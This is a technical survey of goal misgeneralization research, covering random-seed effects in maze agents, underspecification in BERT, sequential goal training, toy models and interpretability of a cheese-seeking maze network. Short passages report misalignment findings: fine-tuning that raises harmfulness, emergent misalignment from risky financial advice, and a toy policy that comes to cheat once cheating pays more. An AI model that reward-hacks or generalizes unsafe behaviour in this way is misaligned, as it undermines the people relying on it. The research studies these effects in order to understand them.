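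An agent heading for one object can step on the other by accident. To measure how often this happens, the experimenters put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so the experimenters treat a score of 80% as a full preference. Some agents trained on a red line scored above 80% when the alternative was a blue or green line, which suggests that they were avoiding the other line, perhaps because they mistook it for a wall.

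### Three colour channels

In their main experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the training levels. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and navigated as well as before. With only a handful of seeds, the researchers could easily have missed these exceptions.

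When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain these results, since the gem was the only yellow object in all three tests.

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from the form in which the agent receives an image. The network gets three grids of numbers, or *channels*, for the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. A network can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and training gives it no reason to prefer one. On a black background, the objects look like this:

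| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | bright | bright |
| Red line | bright | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | bright |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the red channel does the same when the line is green. Each agent chooses the only object it can detect, which makes it seem to prefer yellow.

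In the first tests, red and green lines produced different results, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute to the uneven colours of the game's background textures. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the two colours were much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, about as many of these agents preferred red as green. Many had no strong preference, so they had probably learned to use both colour channels. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, so the seed decided which channel an agent relied on.

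### What the channels leave unexplained

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested whether an agent's choice between a green and a red line predicts its choice between a yellow gem and a red line, as it should if the choice of channel explained everything. Across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). The researchers call this relationship reasonably strong but less robust than they had expected.

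Shape may explain some of the rest. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel. If an agent that relies on this channel prefers the line, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek suppose, it must be using something besides brightness, and the obvious candidate is the line's familiar shape. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it ranked objects by shape and then by colour.

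In a further test, the seed evidently affected more than the choice of channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. They expected no misgeneralization because the agents had just one channel to learn from. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in that channel, the agents again split roughly evenly. The researchers say they can't explain this. One agent even competently pursued a blue line over a green one, although neither appears in the red channel.

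### One agent in 512

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. They found several outliers:

- One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. None of the other 511 did so.
- Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and strongly preferred purple lines.
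- A third lost much of its ability when the maze contained two white lines instead of one.

Researchers who search this many agents and measurements are bound to find some oddities. But luck in the test levels is unlikely to explain a strong preference, because with 1,000 levels the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. How often such agents occur is much less certain, since one case among 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000.

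If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 500 training runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.998, or about 1,500.

| Training runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-500 behaviour |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 512 | 64% |
| 1,500 | 95% |

On one graphics processor, 1,500 runs would take about 1,000 hours in the small maze and 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years, in the original maze. Even then, the researchers would notice the behaviour only if they tested the agents in a situation that brought it out.

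### Models that agree until the data change

Researchers had already seen similar differences between retrained models that classify images or text. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test data, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" became "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

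In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in several fields. They trained an image classifier 50 times with different seeds. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. They argue that this variation helps identify the cause of a failure. If the training data favour a misleading feature, every retrained model should have the same defect, but if the data don't determine which feature is learned, the models can differ.

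Agreement between seeds doesn't show that the training data determined the goal. CoinRun's training levels didn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level, yet agents with different seeds learned to run to the end. A strong inductive bias can make every run learn the same proxy.

The seed also matters in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training a language model, when it learns from large amounts of general text. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different random seeds, then used each version to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was fairly steady, at 62.6% ± 1.2%, but the models differed much more in how closely their choices followed gender patterns in employment, with correlations from 0.1 to 0.7. The results show that the seed can determine which cue a network relies on. Because these models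 only label text, the results don't show that the seed determines what a language model pursues over many steps.

### Seeds in recent language models

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, compared the effects of the random seed in pretraining and in fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the relative positions of cities, then fine-tuned each to calculate angles between pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning problem used cities either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. On problems that mixed the two groups, the networks' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less, except for networks near the boundary between success and failure.

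The difference came from how the networks represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two weak networks to copy a strong network's representation, their accuracy on mixed problems rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the strong network's outputs did not help. The weak networks failed because they lacked a capability, not because they had learned a proxy goal, but the result shows that two models can give very similar outputs on familiar data and still be disposed to learn different things.

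In larger models, the fine-tuning seed affects some behaviours and not others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seeds. The model's scores varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe, but it reasoned in Greek every time, as intended. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models more harmful with every seed tested, though the size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

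Other results suggest that some undesirable generalization is fairly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn a behaviour in one domain, such as giving unsafe advice, and then show it in others. The rate of the behaviour in new domains closely followed its rate in the original domain, even across different model families. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tried different learning-rate schedules on a 32-billion-parameter model trained to give risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and was clearly better behaved. Both studies varied training settings, which is a different test from repeating the same training with many seeds.

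Scale may reduce some of the variation. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that late in pretraining, larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again in their predictions, while smaller models never did. But they compared predictions of the next word, and similar predictions on ordinary text don't guarantee similar behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Testing for similar behaviour would require training a large model many times with different seeds, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that such comparisons are rare because even fine-tuning is expensive. Its own experiments used three seeds, which could reveal a common difference but would very probably miss one that occurs once in 500 runs.

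## Agents trained on two goals in sequence: predicting what they will pursue

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights and trained on a single task. An agent that starts a second task has already learned to pursue something, and some of what it learned may persist through the new training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to fetch one object and then another. They tried to predict from this training history alone which objects the agents would go to in new mazes.

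These experiments study goal generalization, of which misgeneralization is one case, and their test mazes have no right answer. For example, an agent rewarded only for red crosses might meet a blue cross and a red ring. As with the yellow line, its training is consistent with several goals, including finding crosses and finding red things.

### Mazes and training histories

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent sees the whole maze as a 128-by-128-pixel image and moves one cell at a time. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for every other step. If the agent hasn't reached the goal after 200 steps, the episode ends.

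The 12 goal objects combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, using PPO. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. They didn't use blue objects as second goals because they expected the results to mirror those for red, since red and blue each occupy one colour channel. This gave 12 agents trained on one goal and 96 trained on two, or 108 in all.

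Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained a *distractor*, an object that never affected the reward. The findings on what agents pursue come from the first 108 agents, and the attempt to predict this uses all 298.

For the test, the experimenters added a fourth colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, for a total of more than 8 million episodes across all agents. The experimenters recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

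### Turning choices into scores

An agent's 276 preferences could be inconsistent with any ranking of the objects. For example, it might usually choose object A over B, B over C, and C over A. Training does not prevent this, because each maze rewards only one object.

Brown and Young tested for consistency with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Each object receives a score V, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent chooses one over the other:

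P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Suppose an agent chooses A three times as often as B, and B twice as often as C. A's score is then 191 points above B's, and B's is 120 points above C's. These scores predict that the agent will choose A six times as often as C, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has tested that pair. An agent with circular preferences would often violate such predictions.

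For each agent, the experimenters fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every pair once. Excluding pairs where the agent had no clear preference (a gap of less than 10 percentage points), the scores predicted the preferred object correctly in 89.73% of cases, compared with about half for guessing.

The agents' preferences are therefore approximately coherent: 24 scores can summarize 276 comparisons. But a network that steers towards whatever looks most like its training object would also produce consistent scores, because degrees of resemblance can be ranked. The scores also reflect both what an agent prefers and what it can see. The ratings treat "neither object" as a competitor with a score of 0, so an object the agent fails to detect gets a low score, just like one it recognizes and passes by.

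### What the first goal leaves behind

To measure how much an agent values a feature, Brown and Young averaged its scores for all the objects with that feature. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things. The agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. On average, the 12 agents with one goal valued shape more than colour. Of all the features, they valued the cross most. They valued black least, probably because the maze walls are also black.

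Agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. One agent, trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses, learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that belonged only to the first goal scored much higher than it did in agents whose training differed only in that feature. Agents whose goals had included more distinct features also pursued more kinds of object in the test.

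The design of the second stage makes this persistence less surprising. Without distractors, a second-stage maze contains only the new goal object. An agent that would still prefer a blue diamond to a red cross loses no reward, because it never meets a blue diamond. None of these mazes is "distinguishing", in the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, so the rewards do not push the agent to drop its old preference.

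When two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Judging by the learning curves, this may be because the agent could already do well in the second stage by going to red things. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some histories it did not drop at all, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal.

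Reversing the order of training could therefore change the agent's preferences substantially when the two goals shared a feature. The cross in particular often influenced those preferences much less if it came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Latent policy gradients

Each of these networks has 4.8 million weights. Brown and Young asked whether about ten numbers, changing in a simple way during training, could account for the agents' choices. They call these numbers *latent variables* and the method *latent policy gradients*. The method uses only the list of goals and distractors an agent trained on, without inspecting its network or running a maze.

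The first part of the method is a rule that turns the latent variables into choices. A fixed table of numbers, S, converts the ten latent variables into a value for each of the ten features (four colours and six shapes). An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If a maze contains objects a and b with values v_a and v_b, the predicted probability of reaching a first is

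e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 represents reaching neither object, which has a value of 0. Raising an object's value therefore makes the agent both more likely to prefer it and less likely to run out of time.

The second part simulates training. In a stage with one goal and no distractor, the predicted probability of reaching a goal with value v is p = e^v / (1 + e^v). The simulation changes the latent variables in small steps, each in the direction that most increases

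J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is the *entropy* of the outcome, which is highest when p is one half, so it discourages certainty. The constant τ sets the weight of the entropy, to account for real agents not always reaching their goal.

The slope of J has a simple form. Each step moves the latent variables in a direction determined by the goal's features, by an amount proportional to

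(1 − τv) × p(1 − p).

This is positive while v is below 1/τ and zero when v reaches it, so training on a goal raises the goal's value to 1/τ and no further. With the fitted τ of 0.698, the target value is 1.43, at which the simulated agent reaches the goal 81% of the time. Each stage of the simulation runs for 100 steps, and the second stage starts with the latent variables at their final values from the first.

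If there is a distractor, the simulation includes its value in the formula for p. The steps then also lower the value of the distractor's features, and by more the more often the agent would have gone to the distractor.

The table S, the constant τ and a common starting value for the latent variables make up 57 numbers, which are the same for every agent. Brown and Young repeatedly adjusted these numbers to bring the predicted choices closer to the observed ones.

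### A red diamond, then a red cross

Multiplying S by its transpose gives a table of how much training on each feature changes the value of every feature. In the fitted version, the effect of a feature on itself is 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. The effects between different features are smaller, and some are negative. For example, training on a diamond raises the value of circles and lowers that of rings.

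In this example, an agent trains on red diamonds and then on red crosses, and all values start at 0 for simplicity. Each unit of training on a red diamond raises red by 4.87 and diamond by 3.85, and lowers cross by 1.21, when the effects of red and diamond are added together. The value of the red diamond therefore rises by 8.72 per unit and needs 0.164 units to reach 1.43. At that point, red is at 0.80, diamond at 0.63 and cross at −0.20.

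A red cross is now worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 before the agent has seen one, so the second stage only has to add 0.83. Each unit of training on a red cross raises the value of red by 4.10 and cross by 8.47, so the value of a red cross rises by 12.57. It also lowers the value of diamond by 0.44. Adding 0.83 therefore takes 0.066 units, which leaves red at 1.07, cross at 0.36 and diamond at 0.60.

The table below shows the results of the same calculation for other histories. The last column compares a cross with a diamond of the same colour and counts only the episodes in which the agent reaches one of them.

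| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross | Chooses the cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 | 30% |
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 | 73% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 44% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 61% |

In both two-stage training histories, the rule predicts that the agent will slightly prefer the shape it trained on first. The cross gains little value in the second stage because red already accounts for much of the goal's value and gains about a third of the rest. The second stage barely affects the diamond, so it keeps nearly all its value. The same calculation therefore predicts persistence, the strengthening of shared features, the blocking of new ones and the effect of training order.

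These percentages are predictions from a simplified starting point, and the agents' actual choices may differ. The fitted starting value, which is slightly negative, gives a sharper contrast. With it, the cross ends at 1.63 for the agent trained only on red crosses and at 0.28 for the agent trained on red diamonds first.

Psychologists who study animal learning call this effect *blocking*. If an animal has learned that a noise predicts a shock, and a light is later added to the noise, the animal learns little about the light because the noise already predicts the shock. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which partly inspired Brown and Young, explains blocking in much the same way.

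### How good the predictions are

Brown and Young compared their method with four variants and with a baseline that gives each of the three outcomes the same probability. They measured the error by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly and grows as they move apart. Besides fitting all the data, they fitted each method to some agents and tested it on others:

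| Method | All agents | Held-out histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adding values for pairs of features | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
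| Using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

No method that adds up feature values can reach an error of 0. Fitting separate feature values to each agent's own choices takes 2,980 numbers and still leaves an error of 0.125. Latent policy gradients use 57 numbers, fitted to the choices of all the agents together, and cover 89% of the distance between the error from predicting equal probabilities and that limit. Their error barely rises for held-out histories, where the fit excludes the choices of the agents being predicted.

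The results for new kinds of training history are more impressive than those for held-out histories, which closely resemble the ones used for fitting. Data from agents trained on a single goal include no examples of one goal persisting through training on another. A method fitted only to these data still predicts what the two-stage agents will pursue much better than assigning equal probabilities does, and better than any of the variants.

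The version that uses only the last goal does worst of the four, which confirms that the first goal matters. But ignoring the order of the goals makes predictions only slightly worse on the full data, and Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for only a small part of the variation in preferences. They add that their model may not yet describe the effects of order properly. The one-stage fit isolates these effects best, because with a single stage there is no order to ignore. The versions with and without order should therefore learn the same settings, and the gap between 0.185 and 0.202 should come from order alone.

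The method correctly identifies the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs with a clear preference. This figure falls to 79.0% when Brown and Young exclude episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescale the rest. The drop probably comes from the pairs that rescaling adds, in which the agent seldom reached either object. On this stricter measure, the version that uses only the last goal scores 71.7%. Using the rest of an agent's history therefore helps, but most of the correct predictions would be possible without it.

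### Why shape counted for more here

An agent's apparent preferences depended more on shape in this experiment, whereas in the yellow-line maze they depended largely on which colour channel the agent had learned to use. Brown and Young point to earlier studies in which convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, categorized objects by shape rather than colour. But this tendency can't explain the difference between the experiments, because the yellow-line agents also used convolutional networks and trained with PPO.

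Image size explains part of it. In the original yellow-line maze, the objects the agent could see were often only 1 to 4 pixels in size, too small to show a shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, each cell is 16 pixels wide. But shapes were also clearly visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, and the colour channels still mattered there.

The background may matter more. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's clearest colour results come from black backgrounds, where a red line and a green line share no colour channel. In Brown and Young's mazes the walls are black, so the floor must be lighter. If the floor is white, a red cross and a blue cross appear as the same dark shape in the green channel, and an agent that relied on that channel would go to either. On this account, shape carries over to a new colour when the object is still visible in the channel the network uses.

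Neither group tested this explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did train 200 agents on grey backgrounds, where the lines are visible in all three channels, and the difference between red and green lines disappeared. But these agents also lost much more of their ability in the test, so their preferences are hard to interpret.

Shape also dominates colour only on average. In the fitted table, blue (4.8) and red (4.5) are both stronger than the diamond (3.5), which fits the behaviour of the agent trained on red diamonds. Black (1.6) lowers the average for colour, and it might have scored higher if the walls had been another colour.

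### One agent for each history

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that having many similar training histories serves much the same purpose as repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages over dozens of histories, such as the result on persistence, but not for individual agents. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the same training with different seeds, some agents ended up with opposite preferences. Another agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses might value crosses more than the one described above does.

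Using only one random seed per training history also makes the remaining prediction error hard to interpret. A method that uses only an agent's training history must make the same prediction for every seed. If the seed strongly affects what the agent pursues, some of the error is due to chance, and no such method could remove it. Training ten agents with different seeds on each of a few histories would show how much of the error is due to the seed.

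The experiment covers one network design, one training algorithm, one type of maze and at most two training stages. The assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features' values suits objects that consist of a colour and a shape, but it may fail for goals that can't be divided into separate features. Brown and Young also note that much longer training might weaken the influence of salient features and earlier goals. They have published their code and data, but no independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

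### Why an early lead can last

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a companion post from Young's organization, the Cambridge AI safety group Geodesic, gives another reason why early behaviour might persist. Its model is a policy that chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward, with no maze or network. Each update changes the policy's preference for an action by the action's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

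Suppose the policy chooses A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%, and that A and B earn 1 point while C earns nothing. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B are both 0.6 above average. But A's update is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, while B's is only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A's lead over B grows with every update, even though both earn the same reward.

Real training estimates these updates from a limited number of attempts. When Geodesic simulated this from a start where A and B were equally likely, different runs came to favour different actions, depending on which one the policy happened to try early. Something similar could explain why different random seeds lead to different proxies, though the yellow-line experiments did not test this.

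An early lead may not last if the rewards differ. If doing a task properly earns an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1, a policy that rarely cheats at the start can first learn to do the task properly. In this model, however, enough further training always leads it to cheat. An early lead lasts indefinitely only between options that earn equal reward, as is the case for an agent whose intended and proxy goals earn the same reward in training.

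The two models explain persistence differently. In latent policy gradients, the agent learns little about a new feature because an old one already leads it to the goal. In Geodesic's model, the agent learns little about an alternative because it rarely tries that alternative. The maze results don't distinguish between these explanations, and both mechanisms could contribute.

Geodesic stresses that results from toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda also posted by Young, proposes to model how an AI system's motivations and goals change during training, because its behaviour at one moment can fit several different motivations or goals. There is some evidence that early training has a lasting influence on language models too. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement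 learning on tasks with checkable answers overfit to what they are trained on first and then learn less from hard problems. That result concerns what the models can learn to do, not which goal they pursue.

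## Inside a maze-solving network: a goal or context-dependent heuristics?

Saying that the maze agent has the goal of reaching the corner may only describe where it goes, or it may mean that something inside its network represents the corner and steers the agent towards it. Langosco and colleagues' test for goal-directedness uses only behaviour, so it can support only the first claim. Other researchers have since examined the internals of one of the maze networks to investigate the second.

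### Agents and devices

The test comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and goals. The paper defines a *device* as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* as a system described by the function it optimizes. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a piece of behaviour came from an agent rather than a device.

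Langosco and colleagues apply this to a trajectory τ, the sequence of positions and moves in one episode. They calculate how probable the trajectory is under a mixture of agents and under a mixture of devices:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R. Each term is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory, multiplied by η_agt(R), the prior probability of R. The second sum does the same for fixed policies d. A policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its trajectories in the new environment.

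In the 20-by-20 gridworld described earlier, every accessible cell is equally likely in advance to be the goal. An agent takes a best step towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and a random step otherwise. The calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device reacts only to the type of cell it faces, so it can walk straight until it meets a wall but can't choose where to turn in open space.

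The results for the four kinds of scripted path are negative natural logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation:

| Path | −ln p_agt | −ln p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the goal's old place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves until the path meets a memorized route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
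| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If agents and devices are equally likely in advance, the probability for the misgeneralizing policy is

p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev) = e^(−14.1) / (e^(−14.1) + e^(−30)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−15.9)) ≈ 0.9999999.

The agent mixture makes these paths about eight million times more probable than the device mixture does. For the capability failure, the same formula gives 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.05. The published figure is 0.0674, and the rounding of 72 and 69 is enough to explain the difference.

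The device mixture doesn't explain the capability failure well either. Guessing fifty moves at random among four directions gives a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4, also about 69, so the devices predict the moves no better than chance. The test classifies the policy as a device only because the agents predict them slightly worse.

The gridworld has about 400 possible goals, and the probability of a path is easy to calculate for each. In CoinRun, a goal could be almost any function of the screen images, and nobody knows which to treat as likely in advance. One way to find p_agt(τ | R) would be to train a network on each candidate reward and see how often it produced the trajectory. But each network takes 30 hours to train, so this is impractical for more than a few candidates.

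The result also depends on which devices the test includes. A rule such as "head up and right, but turn aside for nearby cheese" is neither one of the 400 goals nor a device that sees one cell ahead. The test can therefore distinguish purposeful from aimless movement, but not a single goal from a good set of contextual heuristics.

### Cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network from Langosco and colleagues' experiment, which varied how far the cheese could be from the corner. During this network's training, the cheese was always in the top right 5-by-5 squares. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. Its input at every step is the whole maze, and it has no memory.

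The network reliably finds cheese placed inside the training area. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top-right corner, and in a few mazes reaches neither. To find out what determines the choice, Mini and colleagues looked for mazes with a *decision square*, a fork where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. From 10,000 random mazes, they kept 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training area.

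The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time. It used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

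The larger any of these was, the less likely the mouse was to go to the cheese. The first had the most influence. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. An earlier post by Mini and colleagues with almost the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, described two mazes in which the mouse took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but not a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

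The effect of the third distance, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, is the most surprising, because an agent that seeks reward soon should respond only to the number of steps. It is also the least certain finding. The two distances from the fork to the cheese are closely correlated, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. When Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with areas of different sizes, straight-line distance from the fork had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in one.

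### Activations that follow the cheese

An *activation* is a number that the network computes at an intermediate stage of processing an image. About halfway through this network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around, inspected the channels by eye, and found 11 in which the pattern followed the cheese. Channel 55, for example, has positive values where the cheese is.

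To test whether this pattern influences the mouse, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in these 11 channels with values recorded in another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by encoding where the cheese is, though they seem to carry some other information too.

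The effect was much smaller when averaged over every square in a maze. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the second maze had its cheese in a random place and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. One of the researchers had expected a stronger effect, although an average over all squares gives little weight to the few forks where a change matters.

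Mini and colleagues then tried to redirect the mouse. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen square in the maze, and let the network finish its calculation as usual. The mouse often went to that square instead of the cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated how strongly the edited network favoured the direct route to each square, scored as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it. In 13-by-13 mazes the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited one in each of the 11 channels. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without deviating only about 1.3% of the time. A mouse that strays can still turn back and arrive, so the edit works more often than that.

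The edits made every part of the maze easier to reach, but squares far from the usual route to the top right were still hard to reach. In the post's comments, one researcher roughly estimated a success rate of 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

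They also tried changing all the activations in this layer. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese to get a *cheese vector*. When they subtracted this vector throughout an episode, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. They built a second vector by comparing a maze with a version whose open path reached further into that corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, and both edits still worked when combined.

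Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner. If these vectors controlled the strength of two separate desires, each should have worked in both directions. Mini and colleagues suspect that subtracting the cheese vector mostly hides the cheese from the rest of the network. In support of this, a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

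A reader of the post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only encode where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations like this one. Another answer was that different channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The reader's objection still seems right about channel 55. The edit shows that making the network register cheese in a place can send the mouse there, but not why the mouse pursues cheese. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) makes a related recommendation, to distinguish the form of a goal representation from its meaning.

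### One proxy goal or several heuristics

On one reading, the network has a single proxy goal and finds the best route to it. On the other, it has learned several contextual heuristics, and where the mouse goes depends on which has the most influence at that moment. The second reading draws heavily on *shard theory*, which holds that training produces a collection of contextually activated desires instead of one coherent objective. The researcher Quintin Pope discussed the theory on the podcast AXRP in 2023.

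Mini and colleagues, who worked in this tradition, speak of "multiple context-dependent goals". That is a stronger description than "heuristics", since each of these goals can guide the mouse through an unfamiliar maze. The two readings make different predictions:

| What changes | One proxy goal | Several contextual heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting square | The mouse seeks the same thing from everywhere | The mouse may seek different things from different squares |
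| Walls | Only the length of the route matters | Cheese that looks close may attract the mouse even if the route is long |
| Position of the cheese | No effect if the goal is the corner, and the mouse always follows if the goal is cheese | Cheese attracts the mouse in some places more than in others |

The simplest single goals do not explain what the mouse does when the cheese is moved. It went to the cheese in 71% of the mazes with a fork and missed it in the rest, so its goal was neither just to reach the corner nor just to get cheese. The compromise suggested earlier, of going to the top right and looking for cheese there, does not explain this behavior either, because the cheese in these mazes was always outside the training area.

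A mouse that valued both the cheese and the corner, and weighed the value of each against the distance to it, could still count as having one goal. It should choose the cheese more often when the corner is farther from the fork. The first analysis found this effect, and a reader pointed out that saving effort would explain it. In the later analysis, however, the direction of the effect was unstable, and the researchers now regard it as a statistical artefact. The most reliable influence is the distance between the cheese and the corner, rather than the distance from the fork to either one. This influence makes more sense if the network learned to respond to cheese in surroundings like those where it had earned reward.

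The mouse always started at the bottom left, but the researchers could calculate the network's preferred move at every square, because a network without memory makes the same choice at a square whether the mouse started there or walked there. In one maze, the network directed the mouse to the top right from a square only three squares north of the cheese. Changes of destination within a maze fit the heuristic reading, but a mouse that weighed two destinations by distance would also change course at some squares.

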